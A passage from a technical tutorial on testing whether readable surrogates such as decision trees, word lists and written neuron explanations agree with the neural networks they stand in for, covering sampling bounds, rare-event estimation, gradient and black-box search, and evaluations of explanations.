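$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon q_i} = \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

The sum $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots$ never exceeds $\delta$, so the total risk of accepting a bad surrogate stays within $\delta$ no matter how many repairs it takes. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first check needs 3,689 samples and each later check needs about 693 more than the one before, which brings the tenth to 9,928.

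If the tester knows in advance that there will be at most ten checks, splitting the risk evenly among them takes fewer samples. Each check then needs $\ln(10/0.05)/0.001$, or 5,299 samples, for a total of about 53,000, compared with 68,000 for Angluin's schedule. Her schedule is meant for cases where the number of repairs isn't known in advance. In practice the tester draws fewer samples than either total, because a check stops at its first counterexample. A surrogate that disagrees on 5% of inputs fails after about 20 draws on average.

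Each check needs new samples. The tester has usually repaired the surrogate to agree with the network on the old counterexamples, so passing them again is no evidence about the rest of the distribution. The schedule also guarantees only a low rate of disagreement. Random sequences seldom supply the counterexamples Weiss and colleagues needed for recurrent networks, so they used a guided search and compared it with random sampling.

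### Estimating rates too small to sample

Ruling out a disagreement rate of one in a billion with the zero-failure bound would take three billion samples with no disagreements. Researchers have developed methods that need fewer samples for a similar problem, estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each approach estimated the probability that a given token gets the highest logit when the input comes from a stated distribution. They used eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and model. They then picked 256 tokens with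 probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once under plain sampling.

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$ that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the change by weighting each hit. For surrogate disagreement the formula would be

$$\text{rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{D(f(x),g(x)) > \tau\}\right].$$

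In the two-input example with $w = 0.001$, a tester could draw only from the small square where both inputs exceed 0.99. That square has one ten-thousandth of the area, so each hit gets a weight of 0.0001. Ten thousand draws would yield about 37 counterexamples and an estimate of $37 \times 0.0001 / 10{,}000 = 3.7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is correct. But the tester had to know where to look, and if the surrogate also failed near (0, 0), this estimate would miss that failure.

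Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to find a suitable $Q$. One of their methods raises the probability of each token according to how much it adds to the target's logit on average, as estimated from the gradient. This method treats the tokens as independent, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination, such as two matching tokens at the end. Their other method can pick up such combinations by replacing one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the simpler method did better on the smaller ones.

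**Activation extrapolation** estimates an event's probability without looking for an input that produces it. In quadratic logit decomposition, the better of the two versions Wu and Hilton tried, the tester records the final activation vector for $n$ random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, the tester combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the resulting $n^2$ artificial activations would produce the target token. With $n = 2^{16}$, there are over four billion combinations. On Wu and Hilton's measure, this method did worse than both importance sampling methods but better than a simple Gaussian fit to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

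The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton's measure is undefined when an estimate is exactly zero, so they first adjust each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that triggered them. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The zeros are the more serious problem when testing a surrogate, because an estimate of zero disagreement looks the same as perfect fidelity.

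Parulekar and Liu also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. A probability of $10^{-6}$, for example, becomes six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activation vectors, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and copies the rest. It moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff, then repeats with a higher cutoff. The product of the fractions kept at each step estimates the probability. These estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of quadratic logit decomposition, but they varied more from token to token. When the error measure penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method also relies on a fitted distribution of activations,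 and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails.

**Extreme-value extrapolation** predicts the worst case in a large sample from the highest scores in a small one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query they computed the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer, and turned it into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that the tail of these scores has the shape of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme values can settle into. The score $\psi_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds then satisfies

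$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

for large $n$, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others must have missed by much more. They were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Jones and colleagues warn that the line they fitted can shift with the particular test set because it rests on ten points. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also combines estimates for individual queries with extreme-value theory. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of queries have a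 risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$.

All of these studies estimate how often a single model does something, and none of them measures disagreement between a network and its surrogate. The extension looks straightforward on paper, because Wu and Hilton define their problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output, and a tester can treat the pair as one model that outputs both answers. The difficulties are practical:

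- Importance sampling needs a score with a useful gradient. $D_{\text{flip}}$ can serve when both models are differentiable, but a decision tree has no gradient.
- Activation extrapolation needs activations from both models. A circuit or a replacement layer has them, and the tester could join its final activations to the network's. A tree has none.
- Splitting and extreme-value extrapolation need disagreement to build up gradually. In the two-input example with $w = 0.001$, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly score exactly zero throughout, so the splitting method would have no higher level to climb to and the extrapolation no line to fit.

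Activation extrapolation can in principle estimate the rate of disagreements that no search could find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy. However, an estimate of how often the surrogate and the original network disagree comes without a counterexample, so nobody can confirm it by running the two models.

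### Use has to match the test

The disagreement rate depends on the input distribution, so every limit in this section holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment distributions are the same, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. For a surrogate, the equivalent is to run it and the original network on a random sample of real uses, which works until those uses change.

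A tester who knows that no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in the test can bound the disagreement rate in advance, because the rate in use is then at most $K$ times the rate in the test. In the original two-input example, moving from the whole square to the small one where both inputs are at least 0.9 makes each remaining input 100 times as likely. The rate of 0.72% can therefore rise to at most 72%, and it actually rises to 68%. Likewise, 3,000 samples from the whole square with no disagreements show only, at 95% confidence, that the rate on the small square is below 10%.

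Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that could come up in deployment. This keeps $K$ finite, but it can make $K$ enormous. If $K$ is a million, guaranteeing a disagreement rate below 0.1% in use requires a test rate below one in a billion, which is far too low for plain sampling to establish. An adversary who finds even one counterexample can also submit it every time, making the disagreement rate in use 100% however rare counterexamples were in the test.

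## Gradient search on images and other continuous inputs

When inputs vary continuously, as pixel values and lab results do, the tester can start from one input and repeatedly change it slightly in the direction that makes the two models differ more. If both models are differentiable, backpropagation can compute this direction for every input value at once, with the weights held fixed. This search can reach counterexamples too rare to find by random sampling, but it doesn't estimate how rare they are.

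### The search step by step

The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which requires a differentiable disagreement score $D$, a step size $\alpha$ and a region $S$ of allowed inputs inside the domain.

1. Start from a real input $x_0$, usually one on which the models agree.
2. Compute the score and its gradient with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score, then project the result back into $S$:

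$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(f(x_t), g(x_t))\big)\Big).$$

4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and keep the highest-scoring input on the path, since the last one isn't always the best.
5. Restart from other inputs and keep the best result of each restart.
6. Round each result to a valid input, for example to whole-number pixel values, and run both models on it again. It counts as a counterexample only if it still exceeds the tolerance.

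The projection $\Pi_S$ replaces a point outside $S$ with the nearest point in $S$. If $S$ lets each pixel change by a limited amount, the projection clips every pixel to its range. The right size for $S$ depends on which inputs count as realistic. Because step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, a small gradient moves the input as far as a large one.

### Flat differences

Let both inputs run from 0 to 1, let the surrogate be $g = x_1$, and let the original be

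$$f = x_1 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.99),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The models agree exactly until $x_2$ passes 0.99, and then the difference rises to 0.1 along the top edge. With a tolerance of 0.05, the counterexamples are the inputs with $x_2$ above 0.995.

The gradient of the difference is zero at 99% of starting points, so the search never moves from them. Ten restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. If each restart always runs for 20 steps, the ten restarts use 200 gradient computations. Gradient search is then worse than random sampling, because 200 random inputs would include a counterexample with probability 63%. Abandoning a start as soon as its gradient is exactly zero raises the search's success probability to about 87%, because 200 gradient computations then cover nearly 200 starts.

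Now suppose the original also contains a small term, $0.01x_2$. The difference has a slope of 0.01 over the lower part of the square, and ascent using the sign of the gradient with steps of 0.05 reaches the top edge from every start within 20 steps. If each step were instead 0.05 times the raw gradient, the input would move by 0.0005 at a time and could need nearly 2,000 steps to get past 0.99.

The second network is further from the surrogate than the first almost everywhere, but its large error is much easier to find because the small error leads the search to it. Improving the surrogate to $x_1 + 0.01x_2$ would remove the small error and leave the large one. The difference would be flat again, so the search would fail from 99% of starts. A surrogate can thus become harder to refute without its worst error shrinking much.

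Following the slope can also lead a search to a lower peak. If the extra term is $-0.01x_2$, the absolute difference rises to 0.0099 at $x_2 = 0.99$, drops to zero just beyond, and then climbs to 0.09 at the top of the range. A search with steps of 0.0005 gets stuck at the first peak, while one with steps of 0.05 almost always jumps over the dip.

Two separately trained networks rarely agree exactly over a whole region, so the difference between them nearly always has a nonzero gradient. A gradient of exactly zero is a bigger risk when the surrogate reproduces part of the original's computation.

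### Step size, steps, restarts and starting points

The best step size varies a lot between problems. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) timed how long its search took to find a first input on which similar networks disagreed. Each step was a multiple of the gradient itself, not of its sign. On photographs the search took 9.3 seconds with a multiplier of 0.01, 1.1 seconds with 10 and 6.7 seconds with 100. On handwritten digits the smallest multiplier was the fastest, and on driving video the choice made little difference. It makes sense to try several sizes, each ten times the last, on a few starting inputs before running the full search.

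The search should take at least enough steps to cross the allowed region. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) allowed each pixel to change by 8 of its 255 levels in either direction and moved it one level per step. Crossing the region takes 16 steps, and they ran 20. On one of their networks, the success rate reached 96.9% by step 11.

As with random sampling, if 1% of starting points lead to a counterexample, 299 independent restarts give a 95% chance of finding one. Restarting from the same point repeats the same search because the method is deterministic. Hao and colleagues started from the unmodified image because they considered a random start less effective in a single run. Over many restarts, adding random offsets to the image is worthwhile because they lead the search along different paths.

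Some starting points are more likely than others to lead to a disagreement. *Quantization* stores a network's weights at lower precision so that the network can run on a phone or camera. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that the original and the quantized copy tended to disagree where the two highest output probabilities were close, and more often on data that had shifted from the training distribution. A tester can therefore rank real inputs by the gap between the original's two highest probabilities and start from those with the smallest gap. The disagreements found this way are often near-ties, though, so some restarts should begin at inputs that the original classifies confidently.

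### Differential testing of networks

DeepXplore applied differential testing to groups of three networks trained for the same task. It takes an unlabelled input that all the networks put in class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and climbs

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2 h(x),$$

where $F_k(x)_c$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms keep the other networks at the original answer and push network $j$ away from it. In the last term, $h$ is the output of a hidden unit that no test input has yet activated, which is meant to steer the search towards unexplored behaviour. For one network and one surrogate, the first two terms reduce to a weighted difference between their probabilities.

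Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks on five kinds of data, including photographs, driving video and malware files. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 that produced disagreement, and at least 1,969 for every photograph classifier. In three runs on handwritten digits, the hidden-unit term reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14% and increased the average distance from the starting image. They interpret that distance as diversity, but inputs that are all far from their starting points can still expose the same flaw.

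Their most useful result for testing surrogates comes from retraining a small digit classifier with slight changes and counting the search steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 starts. The search took 70 steps when the networks differed by one filter per layer and 19 when they differed by four. It took 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. Testing a better surrogate therefore requires a larger search budget. If a repaired surrogate passes a search that its predecessor failed, the repair may have removed the worst errors or only made them harder to find.

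Quantized networks are a hard case of this kind. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compares three small image classifiers with versions whose weights were cut from 32 bits to 16, in some versions only 1% of them. The search starts with 1,000 noisy copies of an image and repeatedly mixes and mutates them, favouring copies for which one network's two highest logits are close, rather than climbing the difference between the networks. The idea is that two similar networks have similar decision boundaries, so an input near one network's boundary is likely to fall between the two, where the networks disagree. With 100 starting images and two minutes for each, the search found a disagreement for 82–95% of images when only 1% of the weights had changed, and for all of them otherwise. DeepXplore found one for 0–21%.

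The comparison doesn't establish why DeepXplore did so badly, but a plausible reason is that the difference between two networks can be nearly flat even where a single network's output still slopes towards its own boundary. But searching along the boundary doesn't solve the problem when the models agree exactly. If both models in the first unit-square example output yes above 0.5, 99% of the network's boundary coincides with the surrogate's.

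The high success rates are also weak evidence about the size of the disagreements, because the search looks for near-ties and stops at the first flip. It even found flips for 85–100% of images after a conversion to Apple's CoreML format that involved no quantization. Xie and colleagues suspect these flips came from numerical or implementation differences. To test whether a readable surrogate is misleading, a search should require a clear preference from both models, as $D_{\text{flip}}$ does.

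Hao and colleagues found much larger disagreements by climbing the difference directly. With $y$ as the correct label, their search maximizes

$$p_f(y \mid x) - c\,p_g(y \mid x),$$

where $f$ is the full network, $g$ its quantized or pruned copy, and $c$ is 1 by default. They used three ImageNet classifiers, each with a copy quantized to 8 bits, and 3,000 photographs that all the models classified correctly. The search made the copy wrong while the full network stayed right on 92.3–97% of the photographs. On ordinary photographs the two versions disagreed only 6.3–8.1% of the time. The average gap between their confidence in the correct label grew from about 8 points to between 57 and 72 points, so these were not near-ties. In one example the full network still recognized a pineapple with 76% confidence, while its copy saw a cairn with 79%.

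An ordinary adversarial attack, which raises the error of the copy alone, produced such a split on only 30.2–50.9% of photographs. It fooled the copy almost every time but often fooled the full network as well. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites a much lower rate on handwritten digits, where only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images exposed a difference between the models under test. A tester who attacks only the original network, or only the surrogate, can therefore miss most of the disagreements between the two.

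The success rate also depends on how the original network was trained. When Hao and colleagues started from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, their search succeeded on only 12.8% of images, against 10.5% for the ordinary attack. Small changes to an image change such a network's output less, which leaves less room for its copy's output to differ.

### People as referees

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used the search to compare networks as models of human vision. They looked for images that model $A$ puts in class $a$ and model $B$ puts in class $b$, then asked people what they saw. Their basic score is

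$$\min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x)\,\},$$

which is high only if both models are confident. They extended it to models that can detect several classes at once, and climbed a smoothed version built from logits. A minimum passes on the gradient of only one term at a time, while the smooth version uses all of them. Logits also keep their slope where probabilities go flat.

For nine digit classifiers, each search started from random noise, and only images that scored at least 0.75 were kept. Some searches never reached that score, and none can if both models assign the same images to the two classes. Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Images from searches that compared two standard classifiers were mostly meaningless to people, although each classifier classified them as digits with high confidence. Overall, the best predictor of human judgement was a generative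 model, which learns what the images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell digits apart. But on the ordinary digits alone, the standard classifiers predicted people's answers better.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digit images by steering the search towards either disagreement between classifiers or uncertainty, and steering towards disagreement had a higher success rate. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) extended the method to a continuous score, the similarity between faces. Layers of different models predicted much the same similarities for random faces, but when the faces were optimized for disagreement, every layer's predictions were clearly distinct from those of every other model.

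Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers, drawn from a set of four, disagreed. They searched over the inputs of an image generator so that the images contained recognizable shapes, and collected ten human judgements on each of 1,008 images. On images made to have a given classifier disagree with another, its answers matched people's 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time.

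The average is near 50% partly because of how the experiment was set up. The two classifiers being compared give different answers on every image, and people had to choose one of the two, so each choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The experiment could still have shown that one of the four classifiers matched people's choices better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. No classifier scored that high in the real data.

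The same classifiers did better, at 64.6–72.0%, on images that the search had aimed at other pairs. Testing a new surrogate on counterexamples found against an old one will therefore probably understate its errors, so each surrogate needs its own search.

People can't settle whether a surrogate is faithful, because the original network's output counts as correct, but they can judge whether a counterexample is an input that matters. With two candidate surrogates, a tester can search for inputs on which they differ, then run the original only on those inputs to see which surrogate, if either, matches it. At least one surrogate must be wrong on each such input, and the search needs no gradients from the original.

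### Surrogates without a useful gradient

These experiments compare networks with other networks or with people. A readable surrogate usually differs from its original much more than a quantized copy does, so a search should find a counterexample quickly and is mainly useful for showing how large the worst disagreements are. Circuits and replacement layers are differentiable, and for a circuit the search can also optimize the patch input or the ablation. Trees and rule lists are harder to search. A tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient doesn't show where the output will change.

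One solution is to run the gradient search on a smooth copy of the tree. The tester replaces each test, such as $x_1 > 0.5$, with a sigmoid function of $(x_1 - 0.5)/T$ that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and weights the leaves accordingly. The choice of temperature $T$ is a compromise between a usable slope and an accurate copy. At $x_1 = 0.6$ the real test gives 1. With $T = 0.1$ the smooth version gives 0.73 and has a slope of about 2, while with $T = 0.01$ it gives 0.99995 and has a slope of about 0.005. At the higher temperature, the search may find inputs where the network disagrees with the copy but not with the tree. The tester can start with a high temperature and lower it during the search, then check every result on the real tree.

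Another option is to train a small network to imitate the surrogate and use its gradients. Hao and colleagues instead imitated the full network, for an attacker who has only the quantized copy, and the success rate fell from 92.3–97% to 71.1–96.2%. When they imitated both models, it fell to 30.3–77.2%. A tester with a readable surrogate normally has both models and needs to imitate only the surrogate.

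Black-box search avoids gradients. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) used it because the PyTorch library passes no gradients through quantized models. The search of Xie and colleagues suits a tree well, since it can work from the original's logits and needs only a label from the other model. Reznik and colleagues used CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the ones that score best. Each run adjusted 130 numbers that control the image generator and could test up to 11,000 images. Searching directly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of their classifiers' input would be far harder. The search is much easier for a surrogate that takes only a dozen medical measurements.

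For a tree whose nodes each test a single feature, the tester can do better by searching each leaf separately. Each leaf is a box with lower and upper limits on every feature, and the surrogate predicts a fixed label $b$ throughout it. The tester starts inside the box, uses gradient ascent to increase the original's margin $z^f_a - z^f_b$ for each other label $a$, and clips each feature to the box after every step. Because the surrogate is constant in the box, only the original needs a gradient, and the surrogate can't cancel the original's slope, which removes one cause of flat differences. A tree with 13 leaves and two labels needs only 13 searches, each with its own restarts, and a leaf that holds 0.1% of the data is searched as thoroughly as any other.

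Rule lists need one more step, because each rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule covers. If the first rule covers inputs with both $x_1$ and $x_2$ above 0.5, the rest of the square is L-shaped. The tester can split it into two boxes, one with $x_1 \le 0.5$ and the other with $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$, and search each one. The number of boxes can grow quickly with the length of the list, so black-box search may be more practical for long lists.

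## Searching over text

Gradient search works on images because a pixel value can change slightly and remain valid, but words can't change by small amounts. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token by a vector called its *embedding*. Backpropagation gives the direction to move an embedding to raise the disagreement score, but a step in that direction nearly always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Rounding to the nearest token seldom helps, because after a small step the nearest token is usually the original one, and after a large step it may be one that lowers the score.

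A text search has to try whole tokens or sentences and run both models on them. The simplest methods only need to run the models, while others also need gradients or another language model.

### Filling in a template

If the inputs of interest share a template, the tester can try every way of filling its blanks. A template with two different names from a list of 100, one of 20 places and one of 20 objects has 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 = 3.96 million versions, few enough to run on a small model. The highest disagreement score among them is the exact maximum over the template. This method doesn't test sentences with any other structure, and each extra blank multiplies the number of versions.

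When a template has a single blank, the tester can try every token in the vocabulary. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put every token into short templates, such as "The" followed by the token, to find out which tokens activate a given feature of a sparse autoencoder. This can reveal a label that leaves out some of the words that activate the feature, but it can't reveal a failure that depends on a longer context.

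### Swapping one word at a time

Without a template, the tester can start from a real sentence, try replacements for each word, keep the single swap that raises the score most, and repeat. This search is called *greedy* because each round takes the largest immediate gain.

Suppose the original network estimates the probability that a film review is positive. The surrogate looks up each word's score in a list, adds up the scores and turns the total into a probability. The disagreement score is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, and the tolerance is 0.3. The search starts from "The plot was rather dull". All the numbers in the table are invented.

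| Swap | Original | Surrogate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| plot → ending | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| was → seemed | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| rather → very | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| rather → hardly | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| dull → clever | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The search keeps "hardly", which gives the counterexample "The plot was hardly dull". Replacing "dull" with "clever" changes the original's output even more, but the surrogate's output changes with it, so the disagreement score stays low. The next round would try every swap in the new sentence, and the search stops when no swap raises the disagreement score. The surrogate probably fails here because the word list gives "hardly" a score of zero. Trying "never" and "far from" in other reviews would test whether it fails on negation in general.

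Trying every swap in a ten-token sentence, a full round, takes 502,560 runs of each model because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Allowing only five synonyms per word cuts this to 50 runs, but it would have missed "hardly", which isn't a synonym of "rather".

Greedy search over text can get stuck, as gradient search does in flat regions. If the surrogate fails only when two particular words appear together, and neither word alone raises the score, the search never takes the first step toward that pair. Keeping the ten best sentences from each round instead of one helps only if the first word raises the score a little. Trying all pairs of swaps in a ten-token sentence would take over 100 billion runs.

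### Shortlisting swaps with gradients

Gradients can't produce a new token, but they can rank the candidates. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current token and $\nabla_e D$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding, then replacing $w$ with $w'$ changes the score by roughly

$$\Delta D \approx (e_{w'} - e_w)\cdot\nabla_e D.$$

For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the current token were at (0.5, 0.5) with a gradient of (2, −1), the estimated change from swapping in a token at (1, 0) would be 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5. For a token at (0.6, 0.9), it would be −0.2. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so estimating all the swaps then takes only multiplication.

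The formula assumes that the score changes linearly between two embeddings that may be far apart, so it is only accurate enough to make a shortlist. The search then runs the models on the shortlisted swaps and keeps the best. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, shortlisted 300 tokens per position and ran up to 30 rounds of 200 candidates each. This takes at most 6,000 runs for one position, compared with about 256,000 to try every token in the vocabulary of the Gemma 2 models they tested. Their score, the overlap between two sets of active features, has no useful gradient, so they took gradients from a smooth substitute and used the overlap itself to choose among the candidates.

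When the surrogate has no gradient, as with the word list, the search can use the original network's gradient alone to make the shortlist. This would rank both "clever" and "hardly" highly, and running the surrogate would then show which one makes the two models disagree.

### Asking a language model for counterexamples

A tester can also show a language model the surrogate and the counterexamples found so far, and ask for inputs on which the surrogate is likely to fail. The tester runs the surrogate and the original network on each suggestion, returns the scores and asks again. Because a language model can rewrite a whole sentence at once, it can find failures that depend on two words together. It can also read the surrogate and, if the surrogate is a word list, might notice that it has no entry for "hardly".

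The suggestions cover only the kinds of failure that the language model can predict. If the original network reacts to something unexpected, such as odd formatting, a search over tokens may be more likely to find it. The suggestions also aren't sampled from a stated distribution, so they can refute a surrogate but can't bound how often it disagrees with the original. Most experiments with this method concern written explanations of neurons.

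### Written explanations and their simulators

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 saw the 20 text excerpts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

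The surrogate is the explanation together with the simulator, so either may have caused a wrong prediction. Larger simulators did better, but as of 2023 they still did worse than people. When a search finds a counterexample, the tester can give the explanation and the text to a person or a second simulator. If that person or simulator predicts the activation correctly, the explanation was adequate and the first simulator caused the error.

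Bills and colleagues also had a more direct score, computed by putting the predicted activations into the network and measuring how much its output changes. This takes much more computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" includes an early case of a language model looking for counterexamples. GPT-4 suggested inputs that might contradict an explanation, the researchers ran the network on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the activations. OpenAI reports that this raised scores, but the vast majority of explanations still scored poorly, and fewer than 1% reached 0.8.

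A high score could also hide an explanation that was too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts. A simulator that marks "stop" everywhere can still get a high correlation. The choice of test texts makes this worse. For one image classifier, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether scores drop when wrong labels are added to an explanation. The correlation fell in 99.42% of cases when computed on all the data, but in only 48.70% when computed on the top-activating inputs plus a random sample, the sampling used for the best-known scores of Bills and colleagues.

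### Testing explanations for false positives and misses

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. An explanation such as "days of the week" implies that the neuron is active on all days of the week and that it is active on nothing else, and they tested the two claims separately.

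A false positive is a phrase that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. To look for these, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. To look for misses, a large body of text was searched for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. The test sentences were checked by hand, which showed that over 95% were valid, and the bad ones were removed.

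On average, neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of what activated the neurons. The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations did carry information, since they scored 0.56 on a measure that combines the two rates, while random pairings of neurons and explanations scored zero.

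The original score missed these errors because it used so few texts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong half the time, but the scoring set has only five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. Searching for phrases that fit the explanation would find the error at once.

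Their combined measure had a correlation of only −0.1 with the original score. All the neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be weak, so this result is poor evidence about neurons with lower scores. They also counted any activation above zero as active, so some of the misses may have been tiny activations that a user of the explanation would ignore.

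They also tested whether explanations pick out neurons that matter to the network's output. In one task, GPT-2 XL names the capital of a country. They took neurons whose explanations mention locations, gave them the activations from a prompt about a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, while neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much more. So even with an explanation of what activates a neuron, its effect on the output still has to be tested. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in sparse autoencoders. Among features with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what effect they have, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

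### Explainers that look for counterexamples

By 2025, searching for counterexamples had become part of writing explanations. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test each explanation on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, because unrelated sentences rarely refute an explanation that is too broad. The agent *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write new sentences from the explanation alone. A sentence succeeds if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest known example. This test detects false positives but not false negatives, because every sentence is written to fit the explanation.

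Liu and colleagues also test explanations on near misses. A language model uses each explanation to write prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets. A very broad explanation does badly on the second set, which lowers its score. An agent then reads the failures, chooses new experiments and rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, its explanations scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for *SAGE*.

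The agent can start from stored text that activates the feature or by enumerating templates with a single blank. Enumeration gave worse first explanations than stored text (72.7% against 82.1%), but revision closed most of the gap (88.5% against 91.4%). The procedure used about 760,000 tokens per feature, which would be roughly 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,000 features. A general-purpose coding agent without a budget limit reached 94.0% on 25 features, but used 13.3 million tokens on each.

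The 91.4% and the 0.56 that Huang and colleagues measured come from different tests, so the difference doesn't mean that explanations have improved. Huang and colleagues tested raw neurons, and half of their test started from passages that activated the neuron. Both of Liu and colleagues' prompt sets start from the explanation. Suppose a feature responds to cats and also to tax law, and the explanation says "cats". The cat prompts activate it, the near misses about dogs don't, and the explanation gets a perfect score despite omitting tax law. The agent also revises until an explanation passes this kind of test, so it has several chances to pass by luck. A final check on fresh text that activates the feature would address both problems.

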